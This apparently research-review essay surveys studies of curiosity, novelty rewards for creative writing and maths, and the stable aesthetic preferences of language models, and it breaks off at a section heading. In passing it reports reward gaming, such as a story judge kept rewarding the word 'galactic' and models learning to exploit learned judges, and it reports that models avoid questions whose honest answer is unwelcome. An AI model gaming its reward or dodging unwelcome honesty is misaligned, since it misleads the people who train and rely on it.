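The predictors in these experiments were small models trained for these tasks. The researchers warn that large general models often estimate probabilities poorly and that gains from in-context learning tend to level off as the context gets longer. The results therefore show that curiosity can work within a context window under favourable conditions, but not that today's chat assistants have it.

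In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), including Schmidhuber, argue that current language-model agents lack curiosity. They call an agent curious only if it predicts how its environment will respond, improves those predictions from what it observes, chooses actions because it expects to learn from them, and keeps what it has learned beyond the context window. They say open-ended curiosity also requires the agent to choose its own questions.

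By this standard, trying many varied ideas isn't enough. One training method that its developers call curiosity-driven gives a model a bonus for responses to which it assigns a low probability. That bonus depends on the model's own text, not on anything it has learned about the world. Voyager, an agent that builds a library of skills as it works, keeps what it learns but doesn't choose actions to improve its predictions. Systems such as AlphaEvolve search for better programs to solve problems that people have set.

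The WorldLLM system meets all the requirements except choosing its own questions. It keeps a set of written hypotheses about its environment, revises them as it observes results, and looks for situations they predict badly. Rewarding plain prediction error worked better in this system than rewarding learning progress, which is better in theory but was hard to estimate accurately.

The position paper by Amayuelas and colleagues presents no new experiments, and its main claim is too strong. The authors recommend saying only that curiosity "has not been demonstrated" in systems whose inner workings researchers can't readily inspect, and large language models seem to fall into that group. The requirement that the agent keep what it has learned is also debatable. A model that forgets every result at the end of a conversation might still look for the most informative question in the next one, which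 would mean that its drive had lasted.

The paper does propose a useful test of that drive. Researchers would offer an agent actions that are about equally useful for its task but teach it different amounts, and check whether it prefers the more informative ones. They would then remove the curiosity reward or signal and see whether the preference disappears. For studying lasting preferences, though, it would be more interesting if the preference remained when the reward or signal was removed after training.

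### Using people's sense of what is interesting

Learning progress doesn't measure whether a lesson is important, as the pseudorandom digits show. OMNI, a framework from 2023, addresses this by using a language model to judge what people would find interesting. According to Herrmann and Schmidhuber, the idea is that such models have learned human notions of what is new and worthwhile from their training text. This kind of filter could steer a learner away from endless minor variations of one puzzle, even if the learner is still making progress on them. The language model in effect supplies the weights that Looks's proposal needs.

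Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that this works in practice but doubt how far it will extend. What is useful for a person to learn next may not be useful for a machine that has different knowledge and learns differently. Language models also have no special access to what they could learn next, and their judgment of what is promising may be unreliable in areas that people haven't explored.

Later systems combine the same elements in different ways. SENSEI learns a model of its environment and explores where that model is uncertain, but what counts as interesting is fixed before exploration starts. AutoDiscovery has a language model estimate how likely a hypothesis is before and after an experiment on real data, and it rewards large changes in that estimate. People supply the data, but the system chooses which questions to pursue. It records its findings in a search tree and does not update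 the language model, so the same kind of finding could be rewarded again in a later project.

If the filter is fixed, a learner that invents its own tasks might find ones that only the filter rates as interesting. Combining the filter with learning progress gives some protection, because the reward for any one kind of task runs out. LitBench's story judge kept rewarding the word "galactic" until training ended, whereas a learning-progress reward for stories with that word would have stopped once the model could predict them.

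## Training methods that reward novelty and quality together

A model rewarded only for novelty can score well by writing gibberish, since a string of random letters is almost certain to be new. Rewarding only quality tends to narrow what a model writes. Several recent training methods therefore reward both, and their results depend a good deal on how they combine the two.

Suppose a nearly meaningless story scores 0.9 for novelty and 0.1 for quality, while a decent one scores 0.5 for each. Both average 0.5, so a model that maximises the average has no reason to prefer the decent story. The harmonic mean separates them:

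2 × novelty × quality / (novelty + quality)

The harmonic mean is 0.18 for the nearly meaningless story and 0.5 for the decent one. For the nearly meaningless story, a small gain in quality raises the harmonic mean 81 times as much as an equal gain in novelty, whereas both gains raise the average by the same amount.

In *Beyond Memorization*, Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) score models by the harmonic mean of originality and quality. They measure originality as the share of short word sequences in a text that never appear in the model's training data, and use GPT-4o to score quality. When they raised the sampling temperature, which makes a model pick unlikely tokens more often, originality kept rising, but quality eventually fell so far that the combined score fell too.

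Post-training did better in the one pair of models compared. On single lines of poetry, it raised originality, measured by five-word sequences, from 0.41 to 0.71 and quality from 0.39 to 0.62. This is consistent with the evidence on narrowing, because originality is measured against the training data and narrowing against the model's other outputs, so a model can write a line that appears nowhere in its training data and still give much the same line to everyone.

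### Giving creative examples more weight

For *Creative Preference Optimization*, Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025) collected more than 200,000 responses to creativity tests, such as finding unusual uses for a household object. They made 42,058 pairs from the English responses. In each pair, they marked the response that people had rated more creative as the preferred one.

Ordinary preference training makes the winner more likely relative to the loser. Creative preference optimisation does the same but multiplies each pair's contribution to the training loss by

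λ_d × diversity + λ_n × novelty + λ_s × surprise + λ_q × quality

All four scores describe the winner and run from 0 to 1, and the λs are their weights. Diversity is the winner's average distance in meaning from other winning responses to the same prompt. Surprise is how improbable the winner is under another language model, and quality is its score from a reward model. Novelty is the absolute difference between how widely the winner's words range in meaning and the range for the winning responses as a group, so a response with an unusually narrow range also counts as novel.

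This method makes only the preferred responses more likely, so it doesn't reward odd responses that people disliked. But its weights have the same flaw as the average, because high novelty can make up for low quality. If the formula includes only novelty and quality, a preferred response that scores 0.9 for novelty and 0.1 for quality counts as much as one that scores 0.5 for both.

The researchers trained small Llama and Mistral models this way. On new prompts, the models scored higher for novelty, diversity and surprise than GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tests used the same formulas as the training, which makes this result less impressive. Ordinary preference training on the same pairs also beat the existing models, so part of the improvement came from the data. Adding the quality term raised quality but reduced the gain on whichever trait the training targeted.

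Ismayilzada and colleagues also noticed that their models were more likely to give unsafe or toxic responses, even to prompts that didn't ask for them. Part of the reason may be that their dataset includes tests of "malevolent creativity".

### Guessing the request from the response

Franceschelli and Musolesi (2025), in *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box*, propose a reward that needs no human ratings. A frozen copy of the original model computes it from the request z and the response x:

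score = λ_v log p(z | x) − λ_o log p(x | z)

The first term stands for value and is high when the request is easy to guess from the response, as it would be from a good sonnet about rain. The second term stands for originality and is high when the model was unlikely to give that response.

All their experiments set both weights to 1, which has an odd consequence. By Bayes' rule,

log p(z | x) − log p(x | z) = log p(z) − log p(x)

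The request is fixed, so a model can raise this score only by writing text that is less probable in general, whether or not it answers the request. Franceschelli and Musolesi mention this connection but don't treat it as a problem. In practice they divide each term by the length of its text, so the equality no longer holds and the request has more influence when the response is longer.

Gibberish can still get the highest score. Suppose that, for a conventional poem, the typical probability per token is 0.5 both for the request given the poem and for the poem given the request. The score is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. For a fresh poem that clearly fits the request, the probabilities might be 0.4 and 0.1, which gives a score of 1.39. For gibberish they might be 0.01 and 0.001, which gives 2.30. The researchers saw a few failures of this general kind when they trained on the score alone, and a penalty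 for moving away from the original model largely prevented them.

They also tested the method on NoveltyBench, which measures how many of a model's ten answers to each prompt are distinct. For a small Llama model, the count rose from 4.3 to 8.7 without the penalty and to 7.1 with it. The benchmark's quality score stayed at 3.9 without the penalty and rose to 4.9 with it. Repeated answers add nothing to that score, so the typical distinct answer must have become worse without the penalty, since the number of distinct answers doubled and the score didn't rise. A Qwen model gained much less, from 3.6 distinct answers to 4.5 without the penalty.

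Poems showed a similar trade-off. Without the penalty, the longest passage that a Llama model copied from a collection of 84,000 poems fell from 149 tokens to 8, but its score for following the line structure of the requested form also fell, from 0.36 to 0.08. The penalty preserved most of the reduction in copying, with a longest copied passage of 16 tokens, while the structure score fell only to 0.30.

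### Paying for novelty only in correct answers

Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, make quality a condition for the novelty bonus. They train on mathematics problems, where a computer can check the answer. A wrong solution gets no bonus, and a correct one gets

bonus = 1 − similarity to the closest earlier solution

The earlier solutions include recent correct ones and the model's other attempts in the same group. The similarity score compares meanings, so rewording a known solution should earn little reward.

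The researchers add the bonus after normalisation, which rescales scores within a group and can magnify trivial differences. If they added it before, training could discourage a solution in a group where every solution was correct, just for being very slightly less novel than the rest. With the bonus added afterwards, if half the attempts in a group are correct, each correct one gets 1 plus its bonus and each wrong one gets −1, however unusual it is.

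The full system also restarts hard problems from promising partial solutions. Across six benchmarks, it raised a small Qwen model's accuracy from 47.1% to 52.0%. The share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 66.4% to 73.2%. The novelty bonus alone accounted for gains of 4.0 and 4.2 points on these two measures. The full system's gains on a second model were smaller, at 1.0 and 2.6 points.

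A bonus that is too large may reduce accuracy, even if only correct answers can receive it. When Hu and colleagues made the bonus five times its usual size, accuracy fell to 41.6%, below the 48.0% they got with no bonus.

Rewarding novelty only in correct answers would be hard to do for fiction, which has no answer key. A developer could instead reward novelty only in stories that a learned judge scores above some threshold, but the model might then learn to exploit the judge. Requiring correctness works well in mathematics because an unusual proof passes the answer check only if its answer is correct.

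### Borrowing variety from a base model

*CREATIVEINSTRUCT* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) uses training responses that a base model and its post-trained version each partly write, rather than rewarding novelty directly. The base model generates tokens where many continuations are plausible, and the post-trained model generates punctuation and the more predictable tokens. Markers show which passages came from the base model.

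The researchers collected 12,000 of these responses and trained the post-trained model to imitate them, including the markers. After this training, the model inserts the markers itself as it writes, so it no longer needs the base model. The table shows GPT-5 mini's scores for the model's stories before and after the training. The variety score measures how much the plots differ in structure.

| Model | Plot variety | Coherence (1–5) | Relevance (1–5) |
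|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.37 → 0.55 | 3.69 → 3.55 | 3.99 → 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.44 → 0.52 | 4.18 → 3.82 | 4.26 → 3.84 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.42 → 0.48 | 4.54 → 3.89 | 4.91 → 4.31 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.45 → 0.50 | 3.50 → 3.47 | 3.36 → 3.02 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.47 → 0.48 | 4.45 → 4.36 | 4.76 → 4.01 |

In all five models, plot variety rose but coherence and relevance fell. The paper's claim to improve variety "without sacrificing quality" is therefore too strong. A separate reward model for writing did score the new stories higher for four of the five models, but Qwen3 32B's score fell from 7.39 to 6.32 out of 10.

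Sahu and colleagues also compared their method with creative preference optimisation on the Llama model. Their method scored slightly higher on plot variety (0.55 to 0.51) and higher on the writing reward model (6.65 to 6.09). It also made small details of the Llama model's stories less repetitive, raising the share of unique names from 12% before training to 25% afterwards.

More varied attempts might also help a model improve during later reinforcement learning, since it would have more approaches to try. The researchers tested this with mathematics problems. On one test, reinforcement learning raised the scores of both the original model and the more varied one by 3.5 points. On another, it raised the original model's score by 0.6 points and the varied model's by 5.0.

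### What people preferred

People judged the results in only two of these four projects. Ismayilzada and colleagues collected 320 comparisons between responses from their five trained models and responses from four rival models. The participants judged overall creativity and didn't know that AI had written the texts. The model trained for novelty, diversity and surprise beat all four rivals, while the version with the quality term did slightly less well. However, the comparisons covered only one task and four prompts, with about 16 comparisons for each pairing of a trained model and a rival.

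For each of 50 prompts, Sahu and colleagues had annotators compare five stories written by the Llama model before training with five written after it. The three annotators found the later set more creative in 70.3% of comparisons and more diverse in 57.4%, though the diversity result could be due to chance. They agreed about quality less often than chance would predict, so the researchers left those verdicts out. Only 14 prompts had verdicts from all three annotators, so the measure of agreement is rough.

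Readers thus have some tendency to find the new writing more creative, but neither study establishes that they find it as good. Automatic quality scores can't settle this, because they only partly match human opinion. Padmakumar and colleagues found correlations of 0.53 to 0.62 between GPT-4o's scores and people's. Franceschelli and Musolesi leave the comparison with human judgment to future work.

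### Whether a word game teaches creativity

If these methods teach something general, practice on one creative task should improve performance on others. In *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) tested this by training three Qwen3 models on a simplified version of the board game Codenames. The clue-giver sees which words are targets and gives a one-word clue to lead a partner to them. For example, "platform" could link "chair", "altar" and "stage".

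The models practised giving clues and guessing. When they gave a clue, Gemini 2.5 Flash played the partner. The reward was the share of targets guessed, minus the share of non-targets guessed, minus the share of guesses that weren't on the board. If the partner picked three of four targets and one of five non-targets, the reward was 3/4 − 1/5 = 0.55. The reward has no novelty term, so an unoriginal clue scores the same as an original one if it leads to the same guesses.

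After training, the largest model improved on 20 of 23 measures across ten creativity benchmarks. Most gains were small. The model's score for long stories rose from 48.2 to 48.8 out of 100, and its accuracy at matching captions to *New Yorker* cartoons rose from 57% to 60%. The 20 improvements are weaker evidence than they appear, because many of the measures overlap or rely on the same AI judge.

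The transfer was also uneven. The largest model got worse at Connections, a *New York Times* word-grouping puzzle that closely resembles the training game. It solved 47% of the puzzles completely, down from 51%, because it reasoned for longer and broke the rules more often. The two smaller models improved on most of the mathematics and science tests, but their vocabulary narrowed. When the smallest model was asked repeatedly for ten unrelated words, the share of unique words fell from 20% before training to 10% afterwards.

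Deshpande and colleagues did not train a comparison model on a game without word association, so some of the gains may come from reinforcement learning in general or from practice at reasoning step by step. The study modestly supports the idea that creative skills can transfer, but it doesn't show that a model came to prefer creative work.

### A loop that looks for ideas by itself

Gwern Branwen's essay *LLM Daydreaming* proposes a system that, unlike these methods, would look for ideas without a user's request. In the background, it would repeatedly pick two concepts at random from a memory store and prompt a generator model to find a connection between them. A critic model would score the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness. Good ideas would go back into the store, where later rounds could combine them with others.

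A thousand concepts make 499,500 pairs, and each new concept adds another thousand, so the supply of pairs would be hard to exhaust. Most pairs would produce nothing useful, which would make the search expensive. Branwen guesses that it would cost at most about twenty times as much as ordinary use, and suggests that developers could recover some of that cost by training cheaper models on the results.

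The essay presents no experiment. Branwen opens by asking why language models had produced no real breakthrough, a question that is out of date because AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics. But people had already posed those problems, while Branwen's loop is meant to find connections that nobody would think to ask about.

The proposal depends heavily on the critic. Suppose one pair in 10,000 yields a good idea, and the critic accepts every good idea and 1% of the bad ones. From 499,500 pairs, the store would gain about 50 good ideas and 5,000 bad ones, which would then feed into later combinations. Branwen calls the search "dangerously self-adversarial" and wonders whether outside reviewers should check ideas before the system saves them. The essay assumes that judging an idea is easier than having one. That is true of many puns, but judges of fiction and research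 are much less reliable.

Such a system would pursue new ideas unprompted, but mainly because its designer had scheduled the search. Outside that loop, the same model might have no tendency to look for new ideas.

### Whether taste requires choosing one's own work

A more radical proposal is to let a model choose its own work from early in training. The argument is that training strengthens only the processes a model uses in earning a reward. A child given a science project mostly learns how to carry one out, but choosing the project and seeing how it turns out also teaches the child something about which projects are worth choosing. On this view, a model needs to make such choices itself to develop taste, especially the kind that lets a scientist reject what everyone else accepts.

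Pretraining gives a model no such choices, because its predictions never affect which passage it reads next. Post-training does let a model act, but on this argument, by then it can mostly refine abilities it already has. A developer who wanted a model to have real taste would therefore have to give it choices much earlier.

An experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein offers an analogy. They raised kittens in pairs, with one walking around while the other rode in a small carriage and saw much the same things. Only the kittens that walked developed normal coordination between sight and movement. This result is good evidence that acting matters for learning to move, but only weak evidence about learning to judge stories or research.

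In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) tested the related claim that post-training makes models treat their own output differently from other text. They had five post-trained models read answers written by all five and measured how uncertain each was about the next token. Every model was least uncertain when reading its own answers. But the base version of Llama 3.1 70B was about as uncertain when reading its post-trained version's answers as when reading other models' answers.

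G. and Lindsey also traced the effect through the training stages of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. It first appeared after training on example answers, and it grew after training on preferences and then reinforcement learning. The first two stages use fixed data, so the effect can appear without the model learning from its own attempts. As they point out, this weakens the link between acting and recognising one's own work. Part of the effect may have a simpler cause, since even a base model becomes more certain after a run of unsurprising text.

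Another of their findings complicates the proposal. When a prompt leaves the topic open, post-trained models have largely settled on one before writing the first word, while base models have not. This looks like planning, which is a kind of agency, but the post-trained models also choose from a smaller range of topics.

Nobody has tested the main premises, that post-training is too late for taste and that early choices would improve it. Some evidence points the other way, since judges of stories and research papers improved considerably by learning from other people's verdicts, without choosing any projects. But they may have learned only conventional taste, and the argument is mostly about the ability to depart from convention.

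Developers could adapt the kitten experiment by letting one model choose its tasks from early in training and giving a second model the same tasks in the same order. If the first model became better than the second at picking promising projects, the difference would be due to having chosen its own tasks.

### A drive or a wider range of outputs

So far, these methods have changed what models write, but nobody has shown that they create a drive toward novelty. There are some signs that the changes are general. Ismayilzada and colleagues' models gave more varied responses on types of task they had not trained on, and Sahu and colleagues' models wrote more varied stories without being asked for variety. But a model can produce varied work without preferring novelty, just as rolls of a die vary even though numbers that haven't come up lately are no more likely than the others.

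The way these rewards work makes this explanation quite plausible. ExTra compares each solution with earlier ones, but the model never sees those earlier solutions, so it can learn to spread its attempts over several approaches but not to check what others have done and then do something else. Franceschelli and Musolesi's reward always compares a response with what the original model would have written, so a model could keep earning it with the same unusual form long after that form had become familiar.

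Researchers could test for a drive toward novelty by giving a model several earlier stories and simply asking for another. A model with this drive should move away from the forms those stories use, even forms it would normally favour. Researchers could also check whether training makes the model choose unfamiliar tasks over familiar ones more often, across different kinds of work.

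## Aesthetic choices that current models make consistently

Before training a new preference into a model, it helps to know which preferences models already have. One way to find out is to offer them choices with no correct answer, many times and in many wordings. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) did this with numbers below 1,000, common American first names, and names for fictional cities.

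### Numbers, names and cities

The researchers made about 200 pairs of each kind and showed every pair in both orders. They asked models for their favourite using 50 different wordings, which came to about 20,000 comparisons per model for each kind. They checked 29 features, including length, sound and popularity, to see which ones predicted the models' choices.

A feature can also win by luck. To estimate how often this happens, the researchers ranked the items at random three times and recorded how each feature would have done if each ranking had decided every choice. The table shows some of the results for five small and mid-sized models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba.

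| Feature | How often it won, by model | Under the random rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger number | 70–79% | 41–55% |
| Name starting with a vowel | 60–76% | 40–48% |
| Name more common among babies born in 2020 | 65–75% | 47–51% |
| Name more common among babies born in 1960 | 34–42% | 48–49% |
| Name more common in the whole population | 45–52% | 47–59% |
| Name with more "bouba" letters | 53–62% | 48–58% |
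| Name shown first | 51–82% | 50% |

The models clearly preferred larger numbers and fashionable names. These results are highly reproducible. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the larger number 69% or 70% of the time at all three temperatures tested.

The preference in the paper's title, for "bouba" over "kiki", is much weaker. People tend to match these invented words with rounded and spiky shapes, respectively, and the models leaned toward names with softer, bouba-like letters. But one of the random rankings favoured those names 58% of the time, almost as often as the models did. The evidence from city names is a little better. The models preferred the softer name 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 49% to 52% under the random rankings.

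Simple win rates can be misleading because features tend to occur together. Multiples of ten won only 37% to 52% of their comparisons. But when Blumer and colleagues built pairs that differed in one feature and otherwise matched as closely as possible, being a multiple of ten raised a number's chance of winning by 31% to 35%. Multiples of ten probably had low simple win rates because they are never prime and tend to have small digit sums, and the models favoured primes and large digit sums. The preference for names popular among recent babies persisted in the matched pairs.

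### How much the wording matters

For most of the models, the results varied more between wordings than chance would explain. Wording accounted for between 1% and 20% of the variation in choices. When asked which item it would "put first", Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly followed alphabetical or numerical order, which is a fair reading of the question. Other unusual results had no obvious cause. Similarly, *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) checked features such as a prompt's length and choice of verb, but none explained why models agreed more under some wordings than others.

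Blumer and colleagues also tested whether a model's choices fit a single ranking. If a model prefers Ada to Ruth, Ruth to Joan and Joan to Ada, any ranking will contradict at least one of those choices. When a majority of the 50 wordings decided each comparison, the best-fitting ranking contradicted 7% of the choices between names, 9% of those between cities and 17% of those between numbers. For names, the figure for single wordings was usually between 10% and 28%, so combining many wordings gives more consistent results than using one.

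A consistent ranking is poor evidence of taste. The model's choices among numbers were most consistent when it was asked which to "put first", with only 0.2% inconsistent, but it was probably just following numerical order.

### Writing a list and then ranking it

Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the list of cities in themed runs. For example, Springdale, Summerwind, Autumnwood and Winterfell come one after another, and 18 consecutive names refer to medieval trades. When the same model later compared the cities in pairs, it favoured some themes under almost all 50 wordings. Ancient cities, places from mythology and towns from the computer game *The Sims 4* did well, while medieval trades and chess terms did badly.

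When someone asks a model for a list of names and then for the best one, the result therefore depends on both which themes the model tends to list and which it tends to choose. These tendencies conflicted here, as the model drew nearly a tenth of its list from medieval trades and then tended to reject those names.

Length may explain part of this. Models picked the longer of two city names only 39% to 43% of the time, and "Troy" is much shorter than "Lumberjack's Mill". Length can't be the whole explanation, because many of the *Sims* names are long too. Testing whether it matters that Gemini was ranking its own work would require a second list, written by another model. The paper is also inconsistent about whether a city's place in the list affects its chances. The text describes a preference for cities written earlier, but in the table those cities won only 42% to 49% of the time, and none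 of these figures differs reliably from half.

### Style before plot

Choices about stories are closer to what most people mean by aesthetic preference. For *Style over Story*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025) wrote 200 story constraints, 50 each for style, events, characters and setting. In the main experiment, they gave six commercial models all 200, unlabelled and in random order, and had each model choose 20. One version of the instructions was plain, one stressed quality and one stressed creativity.

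Models chose style constraints 1.78 times as often as event constraints, setting constraints 1.28 times as often, and character constraints 0.98 times as often. A typical selection of 20 therefore had about seven constraints on style, five on setting, and four each on events and characters. Within style, models strongly favoured constraints on tone and mood over those that called for imitating a named author, and GPT-5 never chose the imitation constraints.

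The instructions significantly affected every share except the one for style. When they stressed creativity, models chose 19% fewer constraints on events, 29% fewer on characters and 36% more on setting than under the plain version. The models also moved from modern cities and homes toward more surreal places. Jung and colleagues see this as a conventional idea of creativity, in which an unusual setting substitutes for an unusual plot.

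The preference for style is only partly stable across models, although the paper also describes it as stable. GPT-4.1 chose style constraints 64% more often than Gemini, a wider gap than any between models for events or characters. The other five models were closer together.

Models don't seem to prefer style constraints because they are easier to carry out, at least by GPT-4.1's own account. Jung and colleagues asked it to choose the constraints that would be easiest to carry out and, separately, those that would make the best story. It chose 11% fewer style constraints when asked about ease. It is harder to rule out that the task itself favoured style, because the models also had to explain how their 20 choices fitted together, and one story can accommodate several constraints on tone more easily than several plots.

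The models never had to write the stories, so these are stated preferences, as are the choices between names, numbers and cities.

### Agreement about songs and videos

If different models share a taste, they should rank the same works similarly. *Understanding Machine Taste* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 373 songs and 278 music videos by 14 K-pop girl groups. Six versions of audio models compared the songs, and 28 versions of vision models compared the videos without sound. Each model compared pairs of works by the same group, in both orders and five times over.

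The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. Unrelated rankings by m judges give a W of about 1/m, so the figures for six judges and for 28 can't be compared directly. The average correlation between two judges' rankings is easier to compare:

average correlation = (m × W − 1) / (m − 1)

Across the 14 groups, W averaged 0.30 for songs and 0.59 for videos. These values correspond to average correlations of about 0.16 and 0.57, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. The models therefore agreed fairly well about videos and very little about songs. For example, one model ranked Aespa's "Next Level" fourth of 30 songs, and two others ranked it 27th.

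Rankings of songs were almost unrelated to rankings of their videos, with an average correlation of 0.06. Different models ranked the songs and the videos, so this doesn't show that any one model has different tastes in sound and image. A good song can also have a dull video. And if the audio models can't process the music well enough to rank it reliably, their rankings will correlate poorly with any other ranking.

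For three of the groups, Wang, Pan and colleagues compared the models' joint ranking of the videos with their YouTube views about a week after release. The correlations ranged from 0.36 to 0.66, but only the highest was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Models may agree about videos partly because they respond to the same signs of expensive production, which would also attract viewers.

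### Changing the model or changing the prompt

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of switching models with that of changing the prompt. They gave models a description of a traveller and a list of 300 American airports, and asked how likely the traveller was to choose each destination. They did the same with restaurants and household products. These are practical choices attributed to an imagined person, so the results bear on taste only indirectly.

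The researchers compared two sets of probabilities using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two sets are identical. Switching between Llama models of different sizes produced divergences of 0.36 to 0.50, while changing the prompt, such as the traveller's age or education, produced divergences of 0.13 to 0.33. Two sizes of Llama agreed on the most likely destination only 5% to 30% of the time.

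Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters more than the wording of the prompt. The result is clear when one model is much smaller than the other, but the difference between the two largest Llama models was about as big as the effect of changing the traveller's age. Differences within the Qwen and Mistral families, measured for a single departure airport, were only 0.14 to 0.28. Simple rewording had little effect, but changing the traveller's age or education changes what the prompt means, so the conclusion is better supported for wording than for prompts in general.

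Other studies also find that rewording has a fairly small effect. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), rewording significantly changed a model's preferences in 10% of the cases tested, while changing the deployment setting did so in 37%. Jiang and colleagues found that responses to reworded requests were almost as similar (0.78) as responses to identical ones (0.82).

### Preference or statistical habit

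A model can give stable answers without responding to the quality of the options. It might favour whichever comes first, or whichever uses more common words. On a broad definition, a consistent bias toward common words is also a preference, but it is weak evidence of taste.

Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results is the usual remedy for position habits, but it can make a strong preference look mild. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first name shown 82% of the time. Choices based only on the names would land on the first one half the time, so the simplest explanation is that position decided 64% of its choices and the names decided 36% (0.64 + 0.36/2 = 0.82). Names more common among babies born in 2020 won 65% of Haiku's comparisons overall, which under this explanation means they won about 92% of the comparisons that the names decided (0.64/2 + 0.36 × 0.92 ≈ 0.65).

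In the extreme case, the preference disappears. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, compare this to a student who always marks the first answer but appears perfectly balanced because the examiner swaps the answers on half the papers. On one dilemma about values, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" in all 20 trials with each ordering of the answers. It mostly gave the same letter in both orders on 11 of 18 dilemmas, compared with about six expected by chance. When it had more room to reason, that number fell to four.

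Won and colleagues also tested eight aesthetic choices, such as café names and colour pairings, and Opus's picks were almost exactly balanced. They didn't check which letters it answered with on these choices, so it could have been indifferent or could have always given the same letter. The models in the K-pop study also answered with "A" or "B". A model that always answered with the same letter would give every song the same score, which may explain some of the disagreement about songs.

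Reversing the question gives a better test. A model that likes one name more than another should choose the other when asked which it likes less, while one that favours the first or more familiar option will choose the same name both times. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) applies the same idea to personality questionnaires, where some items describe a trait and others describe its opposite. Models differed mostly in a general tendency to score items high or low, whereas differences between people mostly reflected the trait.

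In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to what the best thing ever is, and then to what the worst is. Some words scored well as answers to both. After the researchers adjusted for how positive each word was, eight of the ten models still gave common words higher scores as the worst thing ever, and two did so for the best. That looks like a habit, although a reward model scoring single words is quite different from an assistant choosing a story.

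None of these four studies ran a full test of aesthetic choices, which would swap the order of the options, reverse the question and match the options by how well a base model predicts them. Blumer and colleagues came closest by testing both orders and using closely matched pairs, but all 50 of their wordings ask for the favourite. Their results are evidence against a simple preference for familiar names, since names common in the whole population had no advantage and names with rare letters often won. But all the names were already common, and a model could have picked up the current fashion from what people write about baby names.

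Jung and colleagues could reverse their question and ask models which 20 constraints to leave out. If models still picked mostly style constraints, those would just be the constraints that attract attention.

Even a real preference might matter only when the options are otherwise equal. *Failure to Mix* (2025) describes a model that favored certain words when told to choose each of two words half the time. When told to give one of its favored words 49% of the time, it never gave that word. A preference for fashionable names could disappear just as easily if the user gave a slight reason to pick a different name.

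## Whether models prefer creative work and act on that preference

Wang and colleagues had twenty models from ten developers choose work and then do it, whereas a model that picks a favourite name has nothing further to do.

### Long and short versions of dull tasks

One of their experiments used three tedious tasks: converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, sorting words alphabetically and writing numbers as Roman numerals. It also used three creative tasks: writing crossword clues, inventing metaphors for abstract nouns and making up joke meanings for acronyms, such as "Never Actually Starts Anything" for NASA. Each trial offered the model two lists of items for the same task, one twice as long as the other. Most pairs ranged from 5 and 10 items to 80 and 160, and each model made 900 choices.

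The researchers compared how often each model took the shorter list for tedious tasks and for creative ones, averaged over the same range of output lengths. A model that only preferred shorter outputs would take the shorter list whatever the task. If a model took it 80% of the time for tedious tasks and 55% for creative ones, the gap would be 25 points.

Most models avoided the longer list more when the work was tedious than when it was creative, and this gap tended to be larger in more capable models. The gap's correlation with a general index of ability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering. It was 0.58 among the nine that never do, which could be chance with so few models. The stronger reasoning models took both shorter tedious lists and longer creative ones. In the non-reasoning group, the stronger models' larger gap came mostly from their choices on tedious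 work.

Wang and colleagues call this tedium aversion, but an aversion to mistakes could produce the same behavior. Every Roman numeral is either right or wrong, whereas a metaphor can be weak but not incorrect. Models also had to answer without showing any working, and 160 conversions give twice as many chances to make a mistake as 80. Stronger models may be better at anticipating their own errors, which would explain the trend with ability. Long, dull tasks that are almost impossible to get wrong, such as copying out a list, would help separate the two explanations.

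The experiment also never had models choose between a tedious task and a creative one. It measured only how much of each they took on.

### Questions that resemble free-time writing

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues did compare different kinds of work. They first asked models to write about anything they wanted. Llama 3.3 70B then read the results and wrote questions that might have prompted them, in the style of the website Quora. An essay on fungi, for example, became a question about what makes fungi so special. The researchers mixed twenty of these "leisure" questions with 180 real Quora questions in nine categories, then showed models pairs of questions and had them choose one from each pair to answer.

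Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions, often by hundreds of Elo points. Requests to explain a concept came next, followed by troubleshooting. Product recommendations and ethical judgments came last.

This is weaker evidence of a liking for creative work than the word "leisure" suggests. The question about fungi is a request for an explanation, and explanations were already the most popular category of real question. Leisure questions may also appeal to models partly because they seldom put a model in an awkward position. In a wider analysis of 514 questions, models strongly avoided those whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The effect was 310 Elo points, so a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. Leisure questions also call for the kind of text that models are already likely to write, so part of the preference could be habit.

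The free writing was very uniform. Llama labelled 336 of the 400 essays "contemplative" and only 19 "whimsical", the next most common label. Memory was the most frequent subject, followed by attention, and many other essays were about silence or stillness. As with the research topics that models picked for themselves, a drive toward novelty would not produce this uniformity, though again no model could see what the others had written.

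Models differed more when the researchers gave them up to ten turns of "free time" with a terminal and web access. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw Mandelbrot fractals and run Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules produce elaborate patterns. GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. More capable models used the tools more and covered more topics in a session. Skill explains some of this difference, since weaker models got confused by the tools and gave up early. The phrase "free time" may also lead a model to imitate what people do on a day off.

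### Inventing languages and worlds

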